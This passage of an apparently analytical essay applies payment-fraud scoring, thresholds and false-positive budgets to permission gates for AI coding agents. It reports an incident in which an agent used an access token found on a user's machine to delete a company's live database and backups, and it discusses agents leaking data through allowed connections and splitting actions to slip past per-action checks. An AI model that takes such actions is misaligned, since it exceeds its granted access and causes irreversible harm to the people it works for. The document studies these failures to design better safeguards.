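| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
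| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but only 8 of the 18 combinations improved overall. The two models that did best on airline tasks without the gate got worse with it, so stronger agents may gain little from it. Many runs ended in technical errors. Among matching runs that finished both with and without the gate, Gemini Flash-Lite's airline gain shrank to 0.067, which could be due to chance. The other three airline gains held up.

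The search for an undo may not explain the improvement. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B on airline tasks, the researchers let the program use only exact reversals. The airline list contains none, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so the gate refused nearly every change. That version raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Perhaps weak agents change bookings they should leave alone, so any gate that refuses often enough will help them.

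In retail, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges because they are listed as effects outside the system. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes has authorized the return, and it does little harm. POLAR's score covers reversibility but leaves out the other three properties. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the experiment cannot show how many disasters POLAR would stop.

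### Limiting the damage by design

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company hosting the database. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a database in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. The OECD's record mentions significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported.

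Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface too, and to the backups. This makes a mistaken deletion far less serious, whatever risk score a gate gives it, provided somebody notices within 48 hours. But the delay only covers deleting a whole storage volume, so it would not apply to `DELETE FROM orders`, which empties a table inside a database that continues to run.

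To restore an emptied table, the company needs a snapshot, which is a copy of the data saved earlier. An agent must not be able to delete the snapshot along with the data. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises keeping the means of recovery where the same failure can't destroy it, and points out that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove any of its abilities.

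Restoring from a snapshot loses any data written after it was taken. With Railway's daily schedule, that can be almost a full day of orders. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days and weekly ones for 27, so if an error goes unnoticed for a month, only the monthly backups remain from before it.

Narrower access reduces how much a single action can damage. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. If the live database was in a separate project, an agent with a token limited to a test project could not have touched it. The agent could still have destroyed everything in the test project.

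Spending caps limit how much money an agent can waste, but they react late. Google's caps for its Gemini models take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for anything they use in the meantime (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). An agent spending $200 a minute could overshoot by $2,000. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap also covers only one service in one project, requests already in progress run to completion, and storage and computing resources already running continue to cost money.

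Checking a cumulative limit before each action catches violations that build up over several small actions. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 each stay within the first limit, but they total $270 and exceed the second. A check that considers each purchase alone cannot detect this.

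The problem grows with the number of agents. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the unrecoverable loss averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. An emergency stop that acted only on observed losses still allowed losses of 2.2 times the limit when its information arrived late.

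Mohammadi's alternative is a shared ledger that keeps a running total of possible losses. Before each order goes out, the ledger adds a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund, and it refuses the order if the total would exceed the limit. In 300 simulated runs, the company never exceeded its limit. Splitting a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, which defeated the individual checks, got only $459,000 past the ledger. But only 14% of the orders in the rush went through, and those refused included some that made business sense.

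The ledger also depends on correct estimates, and a leaked customer list is hard to price. Some harmful sequences have no quantity to add up. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords, encodes it and sends it to another server. Yang's program checks for seven such patterns, so it can miss a sequence that fits none of them.

Staged rollout applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. If the process kill at Anthropic had started with 20 of the 2,000 pods, a mistake would have affected 1% of them. An operator can also hold back a change until someone has checked it. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes for the user to review before they take effect, and *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's irreversible effects until it has checked the whole task. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) replaces risky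 actions with safer substitutes, such as a draft for a person to approve or a preview of what would change.

Starting small works only if the harm shows up before the rollout widens. For example, a migration that slowly corrupts records may look fine on the first server for a week. Holding changes back can also fail because the system can change between the review and the release.

Neither method helps much with a leak, since one outside recipient may be enough to cause the harm. Restricting the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment, doesn't fully prevent leaks either because, as Yang points out, the agent can send out a customer database over a connection it is allowed to use without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic designed Claude Code's gate never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to switch the gate off or run the command personally.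 That rule works only if the gate detects the leak. A company can also keep secrets off the machines where its agents work, which would have prevented the PocketOS agent from finding a token.

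## How a payment is scored before it is approved

Payment companies have little time to check a customer's history before approving a payment, just as a gate has little time to look up what a command would affect. A purchase that looks odd on its own may be normal for that customer, but the history can run to thousands of payments, so companies do most of this work before the payment arrives.

### One payment, step by step

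Suppose that at 3:10 a.m. someone uses a Spanish bank's card to buy a €900 phone from an online shop in Portugal.

The scoring system first receives the raw fields that describe the purchase. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) uses three years of payments from the Spanish bank BBVA. The records include the amount, time and currency, the merchant's type and country, whether the customer was present, and the longest PIN the terminal accepts. The dictionary explaining the fields is 59 pages long. For online payments, Stripe's system checks whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, as Manapat, a manager at the company, explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*.

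None of these fields shows whether €900 is a lot for this customer. The system therefore looks up a profile, which is a stored summary of the card's past payments, and often similar profiles of the device and the merchant. A profile consists of aggregates: counts, sums or averages over some period. Branco, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection*, describe the aggregates that the fraud-detection company Feedzai uses, such as the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours. For the phone, the profiles might contain these invented values:

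| Profile | Aggregate | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Average purchase | €45 |
| Card | Spending in Portugal in the last 24 hours | €0 |
| Device | Different cards used in the last hour | 6 |
| Merchant | Average purchase in the last week | €620 |

The purchase is twenty times the card's average but not unusual for the shop. The six other cards used on the same device are much more worrying.

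The system turns the fields and aggregates into features, the numbers that the model takes as input. Some are yes-or-no answers, such as whether the customer was present. Others compare the payment with earlier ones. The time since the card's last payment is important because ten identical payments in ten seconds are more suspicious than ten over ten days.

The model combines the features into a risk score. Wedge and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees. Stripe used decision trees together with a neural network until mid-2022, when it switched to a neural network alone.

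Hand-written rules apply alongside the model. A merchant that uses Stripe can block all payments above a chosen amount, and Mastercard (2025) offers banks ready-made packages of rules for particular countries or problems. Rules are cruder than a model, but an analyst who spots a new kind of attack can write one the same day, before there are enough examples to train a model on. Rules also add little delay. One platform runs thousands of them in tens of milliseconds, according to Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems*.

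Who makes the decision depends on who calculated the score. Visa sends its score to the issuer, which approves the payment, declines it or follows up with the cardholder. Stripe works for the merchant and can block the payment itself or ask the buyer for further proof of identity. The phone purchase could therefore get separate scores from Stripe and Visa, based on different data.

### Preparing the history in advance

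If the system had to read all of a card's old payments each time, busy cards would take longest to score. Running totals avoid this. To track the average purchase and how much purchases vary, the system needs to store only three numbers per card: the number of payments n, their sum S, and the sum of their squares Q. After each payment of amount x, it adds 1 to n, x to S and x² to Q. Then

average = S / n

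standard deviation = √(Q / n − average²)

A card with 2,000 past payments takes no longer to score than a card with 20.

An aggregate over a period such as the last 24 hours is harder to maintain because old payments have to drop out of it. Stripe's *Shepherd* describes a system that the company began building with Airbnb in 2022. It keeps subtotals, which Stripe calls tiles, and adds them up when a payment arrives. With hourly tiles, a shop's total for the past week is the sum of 168 numbers, even if the shop took 100,000 payments. Some aggregates can't be added up from hourly counts, such as the number of different merchants a card has used, because the same merchant may be counted in several hours.

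Preparing more values in advance makes the lookup faster but can leave them out of date. Stripe's system adds 99% of updates to the stored values within 150 milliseconds. If a thief makes two purchases at almost the same moment, the system could still score the second before the first appears in the profile.

Feedzai's alternative is to let a neural network learn what to store. For each card, the system keeps a short list of numbers called a state, s. When payment x arrives, the network calculates a new state and a score:

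new s = g(old s, x)

score = h(new s, x)

Training determines the functions g and h, so nobody has to design aggregates by hand. In one of Feedzai's tests, the state had 192 numbers, however long the card's history was. A new card's state starts as all zeros. The system also updates the state after payments that it does not score. For instance, a client may want scores only for online purchases, but a run of cash withdrawals just before a purchase is still useful evidence.

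Branco and colleagues compared this network with Feedzai's production-ready models, which used about 100 hand-designed aggregates each. On data from one European financial institution, the network caught about 10 percentage points more of the fraud at the same precision of 15%, though it stopped slightly more legitimate payments. On data from another, with a fixed limit of 5,000 alerts a day, it caught about 3 points more. However, an investigator can understand "six cards on this device" but not the network's list of 192 learned numbers.

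Companies can also score a payment better if they have seen the card elsewhere. Stripe said in 2026 that there is a 92% chance it has already processed a payment from any given card. For the other 8%, the score has to rely on the payment itself and what Stripe knows about the device and the merchant. Visa's *Risk Essentials* mentions account histories of up to two years.

### What the history was worth at BBVA

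Wedge and colleagues measured how much a card's history improves the score. Their software builds features automatically by combining simple operations. For example, it can take the hour of each past payment and average those hours for each card, so a 3 a.m. purchase stands out if the customer usually shops in the afternoon. It produced 237 features per payment.

The researchers tested their model on 1.852 million payments, with the threshold set to catch about 89% of the fraud. A random forest that used only the raw fields wrongly stopped 162,302 payments. Adding the history reduced that to 53,592. BBVA's existing system, which also used only the details of the payment itself, wrongly stopped 289,124.

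The new model made far fewer mistakes than BBVA's system but would have cost the bank more, an estimated €678,000 compared with €445,000, because it missed more of the high-value fraud. The researchers counted each missed fraud at its full amount and each wrongly stopped payment at the bank's 1.75% fee on half the amount, assuming that half of such sales would go through on a second try.

The researchers then multiplied each payment's score by its amount to get a rough estimate of the expected loss, and chose a new threshold for that estimate. With this change, the new model wrongly stopped 133,254 payments, 54% fewer than BBVA's system, and the cost fell to €255,000, a saving of about €190,000.

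Most of this saving survived when the history was out of date:

| How often the history is updated | Total cost | Saving compared with BBVA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | €255,066 | €189,494 |
| Every 7 days | €305,282 | €139,278 |
| Every 21 days | €314,590 | €129,970 |
| Every 35 days | €322,251 | €122,309 |

Even in the best case, the history ended the night before the payment. About three-quarters of the loss in savings comes from the first week of delay, and a few more weeks make little difference. One likely reason is that the aggregates Wedge and colleagues list, such as a card's average purchase or the number of countries it has been used in, summarise the card's entire past and change slowly. The result is weak evidence about aggregates such as "cards used on this device in the last hour", which are useless after a day.

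The comparison with BBVA's system was not quite fair. The bank's costs are identical before and after the threshold change, so the researchers apparently did not weight its scores by amount. They did weight the scores of the random forest without history, and it still cost €877,000, which is better evidence that the history helped.

The test also used only cards with known fraud. About 2.3% of payments on those cards were fraudulent, compared with about 0.012% of all the payments BBVA supplied. The adjusted model stopped 7.4% of the legitimate payments. If it performed the same on all of BBVA's cards, only about one in 670 of the payments it stopped would be fraudulent. Wedge and colleagues had not yet tried it on live payments.

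### How fast the score arrives

The times companies publish are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the process. Visa said in 2019 that it analyses more than 500 attributes of each payment in about one millisecond, and *Risk Essentials*, online in 2026, repeats the figure. That time probably covers only the calculation. Visa says its newer score for detecting criminals who test guessed card numbers can evaluate up to 182 attributes in a millisecond, but FF News reports that the same product provides its score in 20 milliseconds.

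Mastercard (2024) says its newest model, Decision Intelligence Pro, improves an existing risk score in less than 50 milliseconds, and Foundry's *Decision Intelligence Pro*, a 2026 event listing, gives the same time. But Mastercard's *Risk decisioning* gives the product's response time as 125 milliseconds, citing a 2024 company figure, and in its 2025 material for banks Mastercard promises decisions in under 125 milliseconds. The lower figure may be the time for the extra model alone, and the higher one the time for the complete score.

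Stripe said in 2023 that it takes under 100 milliseconds to assess more than 1,000 characteristics and decide whether to allow a payment, block it or ask for another check. Its current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, refers to "hundreds of risk factors" instead. These counts depend on what a company considers a separate attribute, so Stripe's 1,000 characteristics don't necessarily provide twice as much information as Visa's 500.

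Feedzai's 2020 measurements are more informative because they give a time for each step. Branco and colleagues sent 500 payments a second through the system for a day. The table gives times in milliseconds. The last three columns show the time that only one payment in 100, 1,000 or 100,000 exceeded.

| Step | Average | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the card's state | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.13 |
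| Whole process, from arrival to score | 4.06 | 10.47 | 42.82 | 126.66 |
| Saving the new state to disk | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 398.70 |

Some of Feedzai's clients require a response within 200 milliseconds for all but one payment in 100,000. Saving a card's state can take twice that long, so the system saves it in the background and keeps a copy in memory in case the card's next payment arrives before the save finishes. Reading a state is fast because the states are stored on the same machine as the model.

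Feedzai's usual systems, which rely on hand-designed aggregates, are faster on average, at 2 to 3 milliseconds. But they sometimes have to fetch profiles from other machines, which is the main cause of delay in their slowest cases. The average therefore understates how much these fetches can delay a score.

### When no score arrives in time

Some payments will always miss the deadline. In Feedzai's test of 43.2 million payments, a deadline of 43 milliseconds would have left about 43,000 without a score. Payments can also go unscored when the system is down. Mastercard's *Brighterion ai platform* gives an uptime of 99.99% for a scoring service that handles more than 150 billion payments a year. If payments arrived evenly, about 15 million a year would arrive while the service was down.

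The company has to decide in advance whether to approve payments that aren't scored in time, refuse them, or fall back on something simpler, such as hand-written rules or a limit on the amount. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, approving 43,000 unscored payments lets through about 43 frauds, while refusing them blocks nearly 43,000 legitimate payments. Approving small payments is therefore usually the better choice. It is riskier if criminals can cause the delay, for example by flooding the system with requests, because far more of the unscored payments may then be fraudulent.

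Card networks have a similar fallback for issuers, called stand-in processing. If an issuer does not answer in time, the network approves or declines the payment on its behalf, within limits the issuer set beforehand. The networks also try to prevent outages. Visa reported 99.999% reliability for its network in 2019, with backups that take over when a component fails.

An agent's gate needs a fallback too, but an agent can usually wait a few seconds longer than a shopper, which leaves time to run the check again.

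### Learning from late and incomplete labels

A company trains a model on past payments labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. Many of these labels come from cardholders' disputes, which can take months to arrive. In Manapat's example, a model trained at the end of December uses training data that ends in September and test data that ends in October, which leaves 60 days for disputes to come in. The model therefore has no examples of a fraud method that criminals invent in November.

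When a cardholder reports a fraud, the company still may not know which payment was fraudulent. BBVA's fraud reports did not include payment numbers, so Wedge and colleagues had to match each report to a payment by card number, date and amount. They succeeded for 111,897 of 122,913 reports. Some of the unmatched fraudulent payments may have stayed in the data labelled as legitimate.

Investigators who call cardholders provide labels sooner, but not many. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used data from the payment company Worldline, with about 200,000 payments a day and enough staff to check 100 cards. Their system for finding compromised cards averages two models, one trained on old payments with settled labels and one on the investigators' recent findings:

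score = w × (score from old payments) + (1 − w) × (score from recent findings)

The weight w determines how much each model counts. The second model can adapt to a new kind of fraud within days, but only if investigators find it. Since they check the cards with the highest scores, they may never look at fraud that receives low scores.

Checking some payments at random made detection worse when Carcillo and colleagues tried it. They used 5 of the 100 daily checks on randomly chosen payments, and each of these replaced a check on a suspicious payment. Only about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, so the random checks would find about one fraud every 100 days.

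A method that took less work gave better results. Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random payments to the training data and labelled them all as legitimate without checking. About two of these labels would be wrong, but the model gained many examples of ordinary payments, which the investigators' findings lack. The precision of the 100 daily alerts improved by 5.84%.

Fraudsters also change their methods. Over almost seven years, Stripe saw a shift from mostly stolen cards to a mix that includes card testing, in which criminals rapidly try many card numbers. Its engineers study past attacks to find new features for the model, and have cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. A feature that showed whether a business was under a coordinated attack made less difference than expected, because the model already picked up the pattern from other features.

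Another remedy is to use evidence that doesn't depend on disputes. When Stripe blocks a stolen card at one business, it flags the same device and internet address for other businesses and other payment methods, according to Bakouch in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*. Other businesses get the warning immediately, so a mistake could spread just as fast if the card's real owner was using the device.

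Some companies are also training large models on ordinary payments, which are plentiful and need no fraud labels. Stripe announced one in 2025, trained on tens of billions of payments. Mastercard is building another that learns to predict future payments, with little human guidance on which features matter. In early experiments, it recognised rare, expensive but legitimate purchases, such as wedding rings, better than current models did (Flinter, *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, 2026).

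### Finding out about refused payments

A refused payment never gets a label from a dispute. If it was fraudulent, there is no theft to report. If it was legitimate, the customer pays another way or gives up, and the company may never hear about it. So the company cannot tell how many of its refusals were right, and it has to train its next model without the payments that the current one scored as most suspicious.

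Manapat describes a case in which engineers trained a new model a year after the first, in the same way, and it performed much worse. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so those cases were missing from the new training data. Manapat says that fraudsters adapting could not explain such a large drop.

Stripe solves this by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would normally block, to see which are fraudulent. In Manapat's example, the system scores a million payments from 0 to 100 and normally blocks the 100,000 that score above 50. It instead allows a random 5% of these, or 5,000 payments, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the precision is about 80%. Each sampled payment represents 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through as usual. The normal policy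 would therefore catch 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, a recall of 89%. When engineers train the next model, they give each sampled payment a weight of 20 to account for the payments that stayed blocked.

Using the same 5% for every score wastes money, because payments that score 100 are almost certainly fraudulent and letting them through teaches the company little. Stripe therefore allows more payments just above the threshold and very few at the top. In one of Manapat's examples, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance of going through, while one that scores 100 might have a chance of one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. If pᵢ is the chance that the system gave to payment i, then

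estimated number of frauds = sum of 1/pᵢ over all frauds that went through

The system must record pᵢ when it makes the decision. The company can use these records to estimate how a different threshold would perform before adopting it.

The estimates can be rough. If the company samples 5% of refused payments and finds 50 frauds, it will estimate 1,000 in total, with a standard error of about 14%. Very small chances make the estimate even rougher, because a single fraud that had a one in 10,000 chance of going through adds 10,000 to the total. Allowing more payments makes the estimate more reliable but lets through more fraud.

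Manapat suggests that a company set a budget, such as $10,000 a month, for the fraud it accepts by deliberately letting through some payments it would otherwise block. This is possible because the company loses only a limited amount on each fraudulent payment. But if it let through a random 5% of the database deletions its gate would otherwise block, the first one could erase all its order records.

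## Setting the threshold and the false-positive budget

To block actions using a risk score, an operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a payment or other action. One method is to estimate the loss from each kind of mistake and pick the threshold with the lowest expected loss. The other is to set a false-positive budget, the share of harmless cases the operator is willing to block, and then pick the threshold that catches the most harm within that budget. The two methods can give very different thresholds for the same model.

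### The cost rule

Suppose a gate estimates that the delete command has a probability p of being harmful. Let L be the loss if a harmful action runs, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the command has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking it costs C if it was harmless and nothing if it was harmful, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The gate should block when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

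which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version, in which correct decisions can have costs or benefits too.

If the loss is $1,000,000 and a wrong block wastes $50 of a developer's time, the threshold is 50 / 1,000,050, or about 0.005% (one in 20,000). The gate should block any command with a higher chance of harm than that, even if the command is almost certainly fine. Elkan similarly argues that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

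The loss differs from case to case, and so does the right threshold. In Elkan's card example, the bank earns 2% of a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a good customer costs it $20 in annoyance, while refusing a thief is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud or lead to an arrest. For a payment of x dollars, the bank should refuse when

p > (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

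| Amount | Refuse if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

The bank's threshold for blocking a payment falls as the amount rises, but never below about 2%, because the fee the bank loses by blocking a good payment also grows with the amount. An agent's gate has no such minimum, because wrongly blocking a deletion delays the developer by a few minutes whether the table has ten rows or ten million. Its threshold keeps falling towards zero as the possible loss grows.

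The loss can also depend on who would bear it. Stripe's *Radar*, a guide for card issuers, covers payments that look equally risky but differ in whether the issuer could win a dispute, and therefore in how much it would lose to fraud. Stripe suggests approving the payment if the issuer could win. Otherwise, the issuer may prefer to decline it or ask for more proof.

### Getting a probability out of a score

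*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, while many models produce scores that only rank cases. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, about 1% of the cases it scores at 1% turn out to be harmful. Calibration is very hard to check at a threshold of 0.005%. Among 200,000 actions with that score, only about ten should be harmful, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by a third.

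Training can also distort the scores. Because harmful examples are rare, developers often train a model on a mixture that contains far more of them than occur in use, and the scores then come out too high. Elkan gives a correction. In terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p), it is

corrected odds = odds from the score × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, but only 1 in 10,000 real actions is. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Correcting for the lower real rate changes the odds to roughly 9 to 10,000, or a probability of 0.09%. That is 18 times the threshold for a $1,000,000 loss, so the gate should still block the action. With this model, the threshold corresponds to a score of about 33%, and the gate should block everything above it.

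The correction assumes that harmful actions are the same in use as in training, only rarer. That is doubtful for agents, because their next accident may not resemble anything in the training data.

Instead of estimating probabilities, an operator can try many thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes. This suits a bank with thousands of confirmed frauds, but it doesn't help a company with a disaster that has never happened to it.

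### When a further check is worth its cost

The gate can also send a doubtful action to a step-up review, a further check by a person or another model. Suppose each review costs R, and that reviews stop a share q of the harmful actions sent to them and never block a harmless one.

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p × L |
| Block | (1 − p) × C |
| Review | R + p × (1 − q) × L |

Review is cheaper than allowing when

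p > R / (q × L)

and cheaper than blocking when

p < (C − R) / (C + (1 − q) × L)

Between these two values, the gate should send the action for review. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of thresholds for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is unlikely enough, treat without a test if it is likely enough, and test only if the probability falls in between.

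This example uses the same L and C as before and a review that costs $5. Anthropic's August 2026 figures for q are 13.6% for people and 89% for its classifier.

| Share of harms the review stops | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.0037% | 0.0052% |
| 89% | 0.00056% | 0.041% |

The band for review is narrow with the weaker reviewer, from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 19,000, and much wider with the stronger one, from about 1 in 178,000 to 1 in 2,400.

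The savings differ just as much. If the chance of harm is 1 in 20,000, allowing the action and blocking it each cost about $50. The weaker review costs $48.20 in total because it lets most harmful actions through, while the stronger one costs $10.50.

The band disappears if a review costs more than about q × C, which is $6.80 for the weaker reviewer. If this reviewer also wrongly blocked 4% of harmless actions, the extra $2 per review would make reviewing pointless. Higher stakes don't widen the band, because as L grows both ends move down together and the upper end stays about 1.4 times the lower one. An operator who wants review to be useful for catastrophic actions therefore needs reviewers who catch more harm. Cheaper reviews also widen the band, but they still let most of the harm through.

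### How a budget works

An operator who sets the threshold from a false-positive budget does not need to estimate L. The operator collects the scores of recent harmless actions and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them score above it. With 10,000 harmless payments and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. This method is attractive for agents because it relies on harmless actions, which are much more plentiful than disasters.

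A threshold set to fit a budget changes with the number of cases that arrive. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that a threshold based on costs alone stays the same whatever cases arrive. A bank with enough staff to investigate only 100 cards a day, for example, has to raise its threshold on a busy day, even if the costs of fraud haven't changed.

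Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, by its own 2023 figure, and about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million payments, there would therefore be about 1,000 frauds, and Stripe would block about 1,000 legitimate payments. Only about half of its blocks would be correct even if it caught every fraud, and about a third if it caught half of them.

*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (Bourla, 2026) shows how much fraud a small false-positive budget can leave uncaught. Bourla took real online purchases from the payments company Vesta, trained a model on the earlier ones, and tested it on the last 20% with a false-positive budget of 0.15%.

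| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,141 | 190 | 1,331 |
| Let through | 2,923 | 113,854 | 116,777 |
| Total | 4,064 | 114,044 | 118,108 |

The model's precision was 85.7%, but it caught only 28% of the fraud. It also raised 190 false alarms, slightly more than the 171 allowed by the 0.15% budget. Precision was high mainly because fraud was common in these data, at 3.4% of purchases. At Stripe's fraud rate of 1 in 1,000, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 14%.

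Bourla's system keeps to its budget by regularly resetting the threshold to flag a fixed share of recent scores. This works well when customers' habits change gradually. During a sudden wave of fraud, though, many payments would get high scores, which would raise the threshold and could let more fraud through.

### One model, two thresholds

Bourla also calculated a cost for the same results, counting each false alarm as 13 times as bad as a missed fraud:

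cost = 13 × false alarms + missed frauds

With the 0.15% budget, the weighted error total was 5,393. Flagging nothing would have given a total of 4,064, one for each missed fraud. Under this weighting, a flag lowers the expected total only if its chance of being right is above 13 in 14, or about 93%, and the model's flags were right less often than that.

Bourla also used earlier data to choose a much stricter threshold, aiming to minimise a weighted error count in which one false alarm counts as much as 13 missed frauds. This threshold flagged 241 purchases, of which 230 were fraudulent. The weighted error count fell to 3,977, which is 2% lower than with no model, and recall fell to under 6%. An operator who accepts that weighting would gain little from the model, while one who considers the two errors equally bad would find the 0.15% false-positive budget far too strict.

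Common summary statistics don't settle which threshold is better. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.42 under the budget and works out at 0.11 for the cheaper threshold. Showalter and Wu (2019), in *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud*, tested several models on European card payments and found no correlation between F1 scores and cost savings. They acknowledge that the costs are hard to define.

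Stripe has published a gentler version of the same trade-off. An older guide for card issuers, which Stripe has since replaced, gives approximate results for three settings of its fraud tools:

| Goal | Precision | Recall | Share of authorizations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent fraud | 10–15% | 25–30% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Balance the two | 15–20% | 20–25% | 0.02–0.04% |
| Approve more payments | 25–30% | 10–15% | 0.01–0.02% |

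Moving from the strictest setting to the most lenient spares roughly three-quarters of the affected payments but misses about half the fraud the tools had been catching. Stripe's current guide suggests blocking payments with a fraud score above 25, 50 or 75, depending on the goal, then adjusting the threshold to the issuer's own history. It recommends testing on payments that are at least 60 days old.

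A company can also keep its false-positive budget fixed and look for a better model. According to Bakouch, Stripe's first customers for custom fraud models are catching at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives.

### Why payment companies keep budgets small

Stripe advises issuers to aim for a precision of about 10%, which means declining nine good payments for each fraudulent one. Bourla's weighting calls for more than 13 correct flags for each wrong one. Missing a bad case is the worse mistake under Stripe's target, while flagging a good one is worse under Bourla's weighting.

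Karthikeyan, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework*, consider missed fraud worse than a false alert, because a bank can usually resolve a false alert with an extra check. That is reasonable if the customer gets that check. Bourla's weight is based on a customer whom the shop refuses outright and who then takes years of purchases elsewhere. The cost of a false positive depends on what the company does after flagging a payment, so a single ratio can't cover both cases.

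There is some evidence that customers stop using a card after it is declined. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that people who experience more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. The declines may not fully explain this, since someone who keeps running out of money could have more declines and less use for the card. In the mid-2010s, the research firm Javelin estimated that 15% of cardholders had a payment wrongly declined within a year, for a total of almost $118 billion, and 39% of those cardholders reported abandoning the card.

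Even small losses from wrong refusals add up because there are so many good payments. Suppose a company with Stripe's fraud rate doubles its false-positive budget from 0.1% to 0.2% of good payments. It will refuse 999 more good payments in every million payments. If each refusal costs $10 and the average fraud costs $100, the change pays off only if the company catches about 100 more of the 1,000 frauds. A company usually catches the most obvious fraud with the smallest budget, so each further increase tends to catch less.

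Many merchants seem to refuse far more good orders than Stripe does. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey for its *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, 65% of merchants estimated that false positives made up 2% to 10% of their orders. On average, merchants rejected 5.2% of orders on suspicion of fraud, and 3.5% of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent. Members of the council, an association of payment and fraud specialists, reported rejecting only 2.8% of orders.

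The same survey suggests why merchants care about approvals. More than half of their payment staff rated the share of payments that succeed as "extremely important". A similar share said the same of revenue, and no other measure scored as high. The share of merchants reporting various kinds of attack fell, but the share of accepted orders that turned out to be fraudulent rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric* cites the survey as evidence that false positives are rising while fraud declines, but that decline is in the first measure. Merchants therefore can't safely conclude that they should relax their checks.

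### The same arithmetic for agents

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for Claude Code's gate (restated in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li et al., 2026). We assume, but have not measured, that 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous.

A million actions would then include 100 dangerous ones. The gate would catch 83 and miss 17. It would also block 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only 83 of its 4,083 blocks would be correct, a precision of about 2%.

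The next table shows how much depends on the assumption.

| Dangerous actions | Caught per million | Missed per million | False blocks per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

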